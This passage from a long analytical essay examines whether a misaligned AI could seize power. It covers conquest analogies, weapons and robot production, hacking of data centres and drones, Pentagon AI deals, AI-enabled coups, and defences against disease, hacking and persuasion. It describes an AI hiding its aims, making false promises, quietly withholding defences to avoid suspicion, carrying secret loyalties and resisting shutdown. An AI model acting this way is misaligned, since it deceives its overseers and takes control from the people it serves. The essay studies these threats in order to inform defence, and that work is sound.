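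In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. The attacker wins a small victory, gains allies from it and uses them to win the next one. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese had somewhat better weapons, and more experience of invading unfamiliar societies. An AI might use human allies in the same way, without inventing an extraordinary weapon.

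Barnett objected that disease explains the American conquests better than weapons or strategy do. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, it destroyed the Aztec army's chain of command. Barnett also noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

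Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a population that lost nine tenths of its people would still vastly outnumber the invaders. For a time he limited his conclusion to periods of chaos, but withdrew that limit after reading three history books. His arithmetic answers only part of Barnett's point, because a state whose leaders and officers have died can lose far more than nine tenths of its ability to fight.

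Afonso's example is also only a partial answer, since he wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. The British East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 is a better answer. Robert Clive had only about 3,000 soldiers, but Mir Jafar, the commander of the opposing army, had agreed to change sides. The company gained control of Bengal, one of the richest regions in India, without an epidemic to help it.

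Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps six to 12 other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same fate. The three successes show that such conquests are possible, but not how likely they are.

Local allies made up at least 98 per cent of Cortés's army by the end of his war against the Aztecs. Many had joined because they resented Aztec rule, and they may have seen a few hundred foreigners as less of a threat than the Aztecs. Kaufman and colleagues describe other cases in which an effort to weaken one dominant power helped another to rise. A government that accepted a misaligned AI's help against a hostile neighbour could make the same mistake.

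People today would have some advantages over the Aztecs and Incas. They can study AI systems before any war begins, and they can learn of an attack on the other side of the world almost immediately. But the AI might have more experience to draw on, since it could have read most of what people have written about war and diplomacy, including accounts of these conquests.

### An attacker that does not need to govern

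Most of the wars in Weisiger's argument and in Arreguin-Toft's data had human governments on both sides. Guerrillas often win by inflicting enough losses that the occupier leaves. An AI might not care about public opinion, soldiers' families or its reputation abroad. If it wanted land, factories and electricity but had no use for people, the failures in Afghanistan and Iraq would be poor evidence that it would fail.

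Arreguin-Toft's own theory supports this. He classes both guerrilla warfare and deliberate violence against civilians as indirect strategies, and the stronger side usually won when both sides used the same kind of strategy. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued that many strong states lost because they had less at stake than their opponents. An AI that expected people to delete it if it lost would have everything at stake.

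An AI would have no public to satisfy, but this might help it less than it seems. One explanation for the trend in the table is that democracies are too squeamish to win such wars, and fewer strong states are now dictatorships. But Arreguin-Toft finds that the effect of strategy does not depend on the type of government, and the Soviet Union, a dictatorship, lost in Afghanistan after a decade of brutal war. Still, the Soviet Union wanted a functioning Afghan state, whereas an AI might not want a functioning state at all.

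States in the ancient world often submitted to stronger attackers because they expected to survive as subjects or junior partners. People who knew that an AI intended to kill them would have much less reason to submit, so the AI might face a more united defence than Rome did. It could avoid this by hiding its aims or making false promises until people could no longer resist.

An AI that depended on human workers would need some of them to cooperate, so it would face some of the difficulties of an occupying army. The Spanish needed the people they conquered for labour and tribute. They broke treaties with their allies, yet the Tlaxcalans, who had sheltered Cortés after his retreat, kept a favoured position under Spanish rule. Once an AI could run mines, factories and power stations without human workers, the people who had helped it would have much less to bargain with.

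## Where would an AI get weapons, factories and people?

An AI begins as software on computers that people own, power and repair. To overpower people, it would have to build weapons, seize existing ones, or get people to put it in charge of theirs. Building weapons would take longest and give the most people a chance to refuse to help. Being put in charge of them would require no attack, and the American armed forces already use AI from several leading developers.

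### Building an armed force

Building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Others would notice such a force and stop it long before it could challenge a national army.

Even governments need years to expand weapons production. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, with millions of workers and the full support of the state. Small weapons are quicker to make, and Ukraine's government says the country produced more than two million drones in 2024. But people assembled those drones, largely from imported parts. An AI that tried to build drones this way would depend on many workers and suppliers, any of whom might become suspicious.

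An AI could do without human workers only if robots could replace them. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. In 2023 the world's factories had one robot for every 62 workers, while South Korea, the most automated country, had one for every ten. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place, which cannot drive a lorry or mend a power line. Humanoid robots are more flexible, but manufacturers probably shipped fewer than 20,000 in 2025.

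The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, and its factory can reportedly run for up to 30 days without staff. The factory still needs outside suppliers for parts and electricity.

Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. At that price robots would be much cheaper than soldiers or factory workers in rich countries, but they couldn't do all the same jobs without considerable technical progress.

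If robots could do those jobs, the time needed would depend on how fast they could make more robots. Going from 20,000 robots to 20 million takes ten doublings, which would take ten years if the robots and their factories doubled every year, or ten months if they doubled every month. AI could speed this up with better designs and round-the-clock work, but people or robots would still have to mine the metals and build the factories. The International Energy Agency found that large mines opened in the 2010s had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Exploration and planning took up much of that time, and AI might shorten both. Existing mines and scrap could supply metal in the meantime.

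Chips would probably be the hardest thing to replace. TSMC had decades of experience and government support, but its first factory in Arizona, which it started building in 2021, didn't begin large-scale production until the end of 2024. The factory relies on machines from ASML, which has about 5,000 suppliers.

An AI could go without new chips for some time. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, mostly because of faulty hardware. Even if every interruption had permanently destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost about 16 per cent of its chips in a year, and about half would still have worked after four years. Pumps, cables and power equipment also break, so a data centre without technicians could fail before its chips do.

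Electricity is a more urgent need. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Diesel generators supplying that much would burn roughly 900,000 litres of fuel a day, or about 25 road tankers. Grid operators or fuel suppliers could therefore shut down such a site within days, unless the AI also controlled a power source. Solar panels and batteries would need no deliveries, but the panels would cover roughly 14 square kilometres.

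Forethought thinks AI could eventually allow a rapid, secret military build-up. In its example, a company automates its research, invents years' worth of new technology in months, and raises trillions of dollars for factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones.

The factories in this story are built openly, because nobody could spend trillions of dollars on them unnoticed. Only their possible military use is hidden. The government could send inspectors or refuse planning permission, electricity or imports, but it would have to do so while the company was still admired and profitable.

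### Breaking into what others have built

In September 2026, after Amodei warned that a "swarm" of AIs could soon take control of the internet, CBS News asked computer scientists whether this was realistic. In *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet is made up of many networks, joined by millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems. It has no central control for an attacker to seize, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

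John Thickstun of Cornell University adds that a large-scale takeover would require enormous computing power. Advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export, so he thinks AI agents would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas expects the same shortage to hold back criminals who use AI.

Others in the article are more worried. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says millions of agents could attack at once and around the clock. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compares AI agents to an invasive species and thinks they could in principle take over the internet. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND expects AI to outsmart people, but admits nobody knows how.

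Misra's argument is strong against an attacker that wants the whole internet, but a takeover might require much less. Moshe Vardi of Rice University tells CBS News that an attack could be a disaster without affecting the whole internet. An AI seeking computing power would target large data centres, most of which belong to a few companies. The variety of the world's routers does little to protect those data centres.

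Thickstun's point about chips is weaker against an AI that already runs in such a data centre, because its developer has supplied the chips. The AI would need to use them secretly for its own purposes, or stop the developer from shutting it down. If it had to leave, Thickstun's point would apply again, since a model that fills 13 H100s cannot run on an ordinary home computer. The developer's security staff, the cloud company and the technicians who can cut off the power by hand could refuse to cooperate.

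An AI that seized computers would still lack an army, because tanks and warships need crews, who could question strange orders. Forethought says present military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Once armies widely used robots that could fight without people, an attacker with far better cyber skills could disable some and take control of others.

At that point, varied software would help defenders in the way Misra describes. Suppose an army has ten types of drone with unrelated software, and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into each type. The attacker would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of capturing at least eight types. If all ten types shared the same software, the attacker would have a 30 per cent chance of capturing them all. Forethought fears that armies may end up with shared flaws because the AI from one leading project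 could design most of their systems.

But varied software also gives an attacker more chances to find a weakness. With ten unrelated types of software, the chance of capturing at least one is 97 per cent. Capturing one might be enough, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions after the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

A break-in might take only hours once the attacker had found the flaws. Keeping the weapons would be harder, since drones need charging, ammunition and repairs. As long as people did that work, they could stop as soon as they realised who was in control.

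### What the American military has handed over

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's Claude models were among the few available on classified systems, mostly through Maven, a platform run by the data company Palantir. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, the military used these models in the war with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

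Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes" and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic is challenging this in court.

Other suppliers soon took its place. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* lists agreements in May 2026 with Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX and Reflection AI. Oracle joined later. The agreements cover some of the military's most sensitive networks. The Pentagon says the AI will combine data, help people understand a situation and support their decisions, but officials gave few details.

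By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the official in charge, said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. His main worry was that the model might fall behind its competitors.

The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse the military, but refusing may only delay it if competitors are willing to sell. Having many developers protects people less when a buyer can choose the one that sets the fewest conditions. The dispute also suggests how long an armed force might need to replace a model that turned out to be hostile, though it could switch the model off much sooner if it could manage without one.

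Using AI models from several suppliers protects an armed force only if the models check one another. Michael told Vincent that ChatGPT and Grok had different strengths depending on the mission. If each model does a different job, a hostile model could still control the job it was given.

Most of this AI works with information and does not control weapons. Its use is also less advanced than the contracts suggest. One official said that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect AI to email.

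The Pentagon wants to use more robots and drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply them to all the armed services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the decision to Ukraine, where drones have caused an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, so legislators could refuse it. But according to the memo, if Congress did not pass the legislation, the defense secretary could delegate powers he already had.

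### How speed pushes people out of decisions

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that people still remotely controlled most drones in Ukraine, and that the drones did not cooperate with one another. He expects competition to change this, probably over several decades.

Militaries have already given machines control over when to fire in one small area, air and missile defence. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because people would react too slowly. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and the machine then controls when to fire. In 2003, American Patriot air defences shot at friendly aircraft in several incidents.

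Scharre thinks this kind of fighting could spread along a whole front. Armies have squads, companies and battalions partly because one commander cannot direct 10,000 soldiers individually. A network of 10,000 drones could coordinate itself and respond at once to every enemy move. People might still set general aims, as a coach does from the sidelines, but they could not intervene in each decision.

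Suppose ten officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing targets that an AI has proposed. They have six minutes for each target if the AI proposes 1,000 a day, but only 36 seconds if it proposes 10,000. The officers formally approve every attack in both cases, but in the second they have little chance of noticing a mistake or a deliberate deception.

Scharre compares the danger to the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs have caused before people could react. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but war has no similar safeguard.

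Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect people to lose their place in such decisions. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They think China and Russia also have other reasons to automate, because their working-age populations are shrinking and an authoritarian government may fear its own soldiers.

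Scharre is more cautious. He says armies are often conservative, senior American officers want people to stay in control, and victory depends more on using a technology well than on getting it first. His timescale of decades may be too long if AI research speeds up sharply, but training, procurement and building trust would still take time. An AI seeking control of weapons would have to behave well throughout that period.

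### Rules on weapons and nuclear launch

American policy requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has defined that phrase clearly, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. According to the guidance, the speed of war and enemies' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The guidance also warns against relying too much on AI. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

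Congress may set firmer limits. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law requiring that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also calls for records of how a system chose its targets and for tests against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's proposed budget removes two thirds of the funding for the office that would oversee these tests.

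Companies set their own limits. OpenAI says its AI will not direct autonomous weapons or make high-risk decisions automatically. But The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* notes that legal experts doubt such promises mean much unless the contract spells them out. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that one company's agreement requires human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

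The rule is clearest for nuclear launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would let it help choose targets. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes proposals by American and Chinese specialists to also stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own initiative. Neither government has officially adopted the proposals.

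A person who makes the final decision to launch still depends on the information they receive. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) explains that American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and that AI could help process and check the data. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. If an AI supplied the evidence for such a judgement, keeping a person in charge of the launch would give less protection.

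### Coups without soldiers

Someone trying to seize power usually needs many people to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought argues that AI could remove this protection in three ways.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only that leader. A head of state might demand this openly as commander of the armed forces, especially during a crisis that seemed to leave no time for safeguards. After a coup, the new ruler could also use AI to replace striking workers, and later the people who had supported the coup.

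AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of a company might tell its AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the armed forces might buy robots that passed every test but then obeyed the wrong person. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a certain moment, but Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Secretly inserting it into a leading model would also be very difficult today because it takes a lot of technical work.

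Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons research. This danger is greatest when one developer is far ahead, but it exists even when there are rival developers. A president could gain control of a country's military AI even if that AI were not better than everyone else's.

Automation would make resistance less likely to work, because much resistance consists of people refusing to do their jobs. A general strike would have little effect on a government whose AI could run the power stations, and soldiers who refused orders would have little effect if robots could carry them out instead. Until automation goes that far, workers and soldiers keep some power to resist. But a coup may need only a small part of the army, so the danger could begin well before robots have replaced most soldiers.

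Forethought is mainly concerned about people seizing power, because its argument does not depend on AI being misaligned. Heads of state, military officials and company leaders also start with authority that a rogue AI would have to gain. But if the plotters' AI were secretly misaligned, Forethought thinks their coup might succeed only until the AI took power from them.

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup, and that AI refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon has moved towards using several suppliers, but Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that it asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a tool could help with ordinary military work that a cautious commercial model might wrongly decline, but it would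 also be less likely to refuse an order to help with a coup.

An AI that can refuse illegal orders has to judge for itself which orders are legal. A misaligned AI could use that freedom to disobey a commander trying to stop it. Requiring several people to approve major orders would avoid this problem, because a person would do the refusing.

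## Could defenders with weaker AI hold out?

Defenders might not need AI as good as the attacker's if stopping an attack is easier than carrying it out. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that this could be true of disease, hacking and persuasion. His critics doubt that anyone would be free to build the defences in time.

### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

In the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI silently spreads engineered diseases around the world, then kills most people within hours and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. Buterin objects that the leader's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay much the same. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people seem no better protected against infection than they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by then, the second-strongest should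 be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction, because he expects the leaders to have absorbed or crushed their rivals by then, so the same AIs would invent the cures and plan the attack. Buterin's argument therefore depends on the second-strongest AI being independent of the strongest and loyal to people.

Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He claims only that the AI is unlikely to win quickly and cleanly, and even that depends on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

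### Stopping a disease

Buterin proposes three kinds of protection against airborne disease. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air. People would learn within hours that they were infected through automatic tests, which would also be used to check the environment for previously unknown viruses. New treatments would strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once.

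As a rough illustration, he supposes that cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of 4, immediate knowledge of infection by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he says would stop even measles from spreading.

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if that number stays below one. In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects about 15 others. Dividing that number by 18 would reduce it to 0.83, and an outbreak would die out after an average of about six infections for each original case.

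That result depends on everyone having all three protections. If each one reaches only half the population, cleaner air cuts average transmission to 62.5 per cent of its former level, halfway between 100 and 25. The same simple average gives 67 per cent for testing and 83 per cent for the immune treatment. Together, the three protections then reduce transmission only about 2.9-fold.

| Share of people each measure reaches | Combined reduction | New cases per case, measles | New cases per case, a disease that starts at 3 |
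|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Stopping measles would take about 97 per cent coverage. Powered filters and lamps could not reach that level worldwide without a lot of other construction, because roughly 700 million people, nearly a tenth of the world, have no electricity. Partial coverage would do much more against a less infectious disease. Half coverage would almost have stopped the first strain of Covid-19, which is close to the disease in the last column.

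The simple average also assumes that each measure reaches a different random half of the population and that everyone mixes evenly. If the same half had all three measures, each measles case would still lead to about eight more. Unprotected people who mostly met one another would be nearly as exposed as before.

Buterin accepts that deployment is slow today, but the scenario assumes technology that could make it much faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that defence keeps up in practice. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he asks why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. He adds that Covid-19 led neither to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous nor to massive investment in defences. He said he had not yet read Buterin's essay and was responding to the general hope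 that defensive AI will stay ahead.

His examples show that people often don't pay for protection they could have. A faster AI alone would not fix that, since filters have been available for decades and most buildings still lack good ones. Another commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than one per cent of people would be prepared. That may be too pessimistic about clean air, because a building's owner can install filters that protect everyone inside, including people who have never thought about the danger.

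The best-known laboratory trial of what AI adds to the threat found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. Of those with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners using mid-2025 models, who would be far less capable than a superhuman AI with its own laboratories and skilled helpers.

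### Who would build the defences?

Demski raises the problem that in AI 2027, AIs would invent and produce the defences, and the best AIs all belong to one hostile coalition. They could fail to produce a defence that would stop their attack, or produce a poor version of it. Faster technology would make this problem worse. Demski also expects a superintelligence to find a better way to kill people than any plan a person can think of, so a defence against the scenario's particular weapons might not help.

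This objection is strongest against inventions that only an advanced AI could make, such as Buterin's idea of a wearable device that prints and injects an antidote on the spot. It is weaker against air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which people already know how to make and test. Defenders using these also don't have to predict which airborne disease an attacker will use, though filters and lamps would do nothing against poison or drones.

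Davidson replies that an AI could not safely withhold good defences. A company's employees, who do not want to die, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the employees would have some evidence that it was holding back. They could then train it to stop, which might also remove its misalignment.

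Kokotajlo thinks an AI could avoid suspicion quite easily. It could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would defeat its plans, and people would not agree that the omission was sinister. He compares this to how the public views OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten things the company should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and he thinks it might well be doing none of them, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions.

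Finnveden objected that a company whose whole staff demanded defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a different position. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and worried about China and terrorists, while only a few junior employees feared it.

So Davidson's test needs employees who are suspicious before they have proof. It also works only for defences that human experts can think of. If the missing invention is beyond them, the AI will simply seem unable to produce it. Training the AI whenever it is caught holding back might also teach it to hold back only where people can't tell.

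A second developer with a different AI could run the same comparison more effectively. Even if its model was several months behind, it might suggest a defence that neither the first AI nor the experts had mentioned. This is one of the clearest ways a weaker AI could help people, as long as it was not secretly on the attacker's side.

### Finding flaws before an attacker does

Buterin expects defenders to win in computer security in the long run, though many security specialists expect attackers to keep finding ways in indefinitely. His reason is that a program has only so many flaws, and its developer can look for them first. If everyone had good AI tools for finding flaws, developers would run them before releasing anything. They could also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He argues that if millions of superintelligent copies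 cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

His main evidence is a falling trend in the number of flaws per thousand lines of carefully written code. The trend comes from a survey compiled by an OpenAI research tool, so it is weak support for a claim about every important computer. He also allows that flaws will remain in less critical software and in systems whose designers did not fully work out what they wanted. In the shorter term, an attacker with exclusive access to a much better tool would still find many flaws.

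Clean code matters more than matching the attacker's AI, as a simple example shows. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws. The defender's AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one, and the attacker's better AI has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one that remains. The attacker then has an 86 per cent chance of getting in. Giving the defender an AI as good as the attacker's lowers this only to 62 per cent. But if careful design had left just two flaws, the chance would be 18 per cent even with the weaker AI. The true figures would be somewhat lower, since a flaw that one AI misses is probably hard for the other to find.

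The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how fast the attacking side is improving. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures the length of security task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than either trend implied.

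These estimates become unreliable for the most capable models. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. To compare models over time, AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the estimates understate what the models can do with more tokens.

AISI tests complete attacks on simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. But these networks had no active defenders, the models began with access to the network, and AISI did not penalise them for actions that would have set off security alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

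By December the test was much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

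Even this network had no security staff, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. It ran automatic protection on individual computers, but AISI had turned off some standard Windows defences for technical reasons. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, though the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

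The results therefore apply mainly to victims who are not watching for intruders. They weaken any plan that relies on a network's built-in security alone, but they do not test Buterin's scenario, in which a defender's AI looks for intruders and shuts them out. A more relevant test would have a new model attack a network while a model from six or 12 months earlier defended it. Researchers could then vary the age of the defending model to measure how far behind the attacker it could be and still protect the network.

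There is some evidence that older models help defenders prepare. AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses that its engineers could fix. One took five steps to exploit, and routine checks would probably have missed it. Every model found something worth fixing, and AISI expects the same of any recent language model. Older models help most with neglected systems, where a defender can remove many flaws with little effort. They help less when a system must withstand a determined attacker, who needs only one flaw that the older model missed.

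In security, too, defenders have sometimes had the better tools first, contrary to Yudkowsky's pessimism. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag of open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have four to seven months to look for flaws before anyone can download a similar model with no safeguards. This head start protects people from criminals who rely on open-weight models, but not from a misaligned frontier model, which has its own abilities from the first day, while most defenders wait for permission to use them.

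An organisation that could use GPT-6.2 Astra freely could test a network like AISI's for less than many security consultants charge for an hour, so money would not be the main obstacle. Acting on the results takes longer. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect old equipment they cannot repair, and practise isolating and restoring their systems. This advice, which he says is not new, protects only the organisations that have followed it.

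### Resisting persuasion

An AI might not need weapons or stolen passwords if it could convince people to leave it in charge. Buterin suggests giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest and warns them about manipulation. A person facing a very persuasive AI would then have help from a slightly less capable one. In Taiwan, an app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone for signs of fraud and rumour. Since it would take time for everyone to adopt such AIs, Buterin would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff. He also hopes that people will get their information from many separate sources, so that no single AI can influence them all.

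Kokotajlo objects that nobody in his scenario could supply the adviser. Only the Chinese developer has comparable models, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust them anyway.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the size of the threat easier to judge. It reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people and 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which it was. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, except for the untrained group, whose best performers received £10.

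| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Untrained people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 payment to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

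Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had told them false things.

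The speed limit is the most useful of these findings for defenders, because anyone can impose one without having a better AI. A government could require AI advice to be short, written and open to checking before a decision. An adviser of the kind Buterin wants could also check claims much faster than the user could. The experiments did not include such an adviser, so they do not show how much of the effect it would remove.

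The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders had no detectable effect by then, and neither they nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. People who spoke to an AI once would mostly return to their old opinions.

But an AI that officials consulted every day could repeat its arguments over months, and the study did not test such prolonged contact. The participants were volunteers who discussed policy with strangers for a median of 14 minutes. A general deciding whether to hand over control of weapons would have more at stake and colleagues to consult, but might also trust the AI because it had given good advice for years. The study makes it plausible that AI could win many arguments, but gives little idea of how many it would have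 to win to disarm a government.

### When protection is not enough

Buterin prefers defences that make people harder to hurt to a powerful authority that hunts down every threat, because a hostile AI could take over the authority and use it against people. Kokotajlo would also choose protection if he could, but he thinks it is often impractical. His example is murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because nobody could go through life in body armour. He reasons the same way about superintelligence and concludes that the most powerful AIs at any time have to be trustworthy, even if weaker ones are not. He believes attack generally beats defence with advanced AI.

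The balance between attack and defense probably depends on the kind of attack. Cleaning the air protects people against many diseases at once, and developers can keep removing flaws from a program until few are left. Physical force is harder to defend against because the attacker can choose where to concentrate it. If 100 drones could strike any one of 1,000 power stations, and each station needed its own 100 interceptors because they could not move between stations in time, the defenders would need 100,000 interceptors. Advance warning and more mobile interceptors would reduce that number, and an attacker that wanted to rule would eventually have to take many of the stations.

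Kokotajlo similarly argues that even if France's electricity grid and computer networks could withstand a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories under the AI's control. He accepts that Buterin's conditions might prevent a sudden, complete victory, and he expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in AI 2027, but he still thinks the AI would win.

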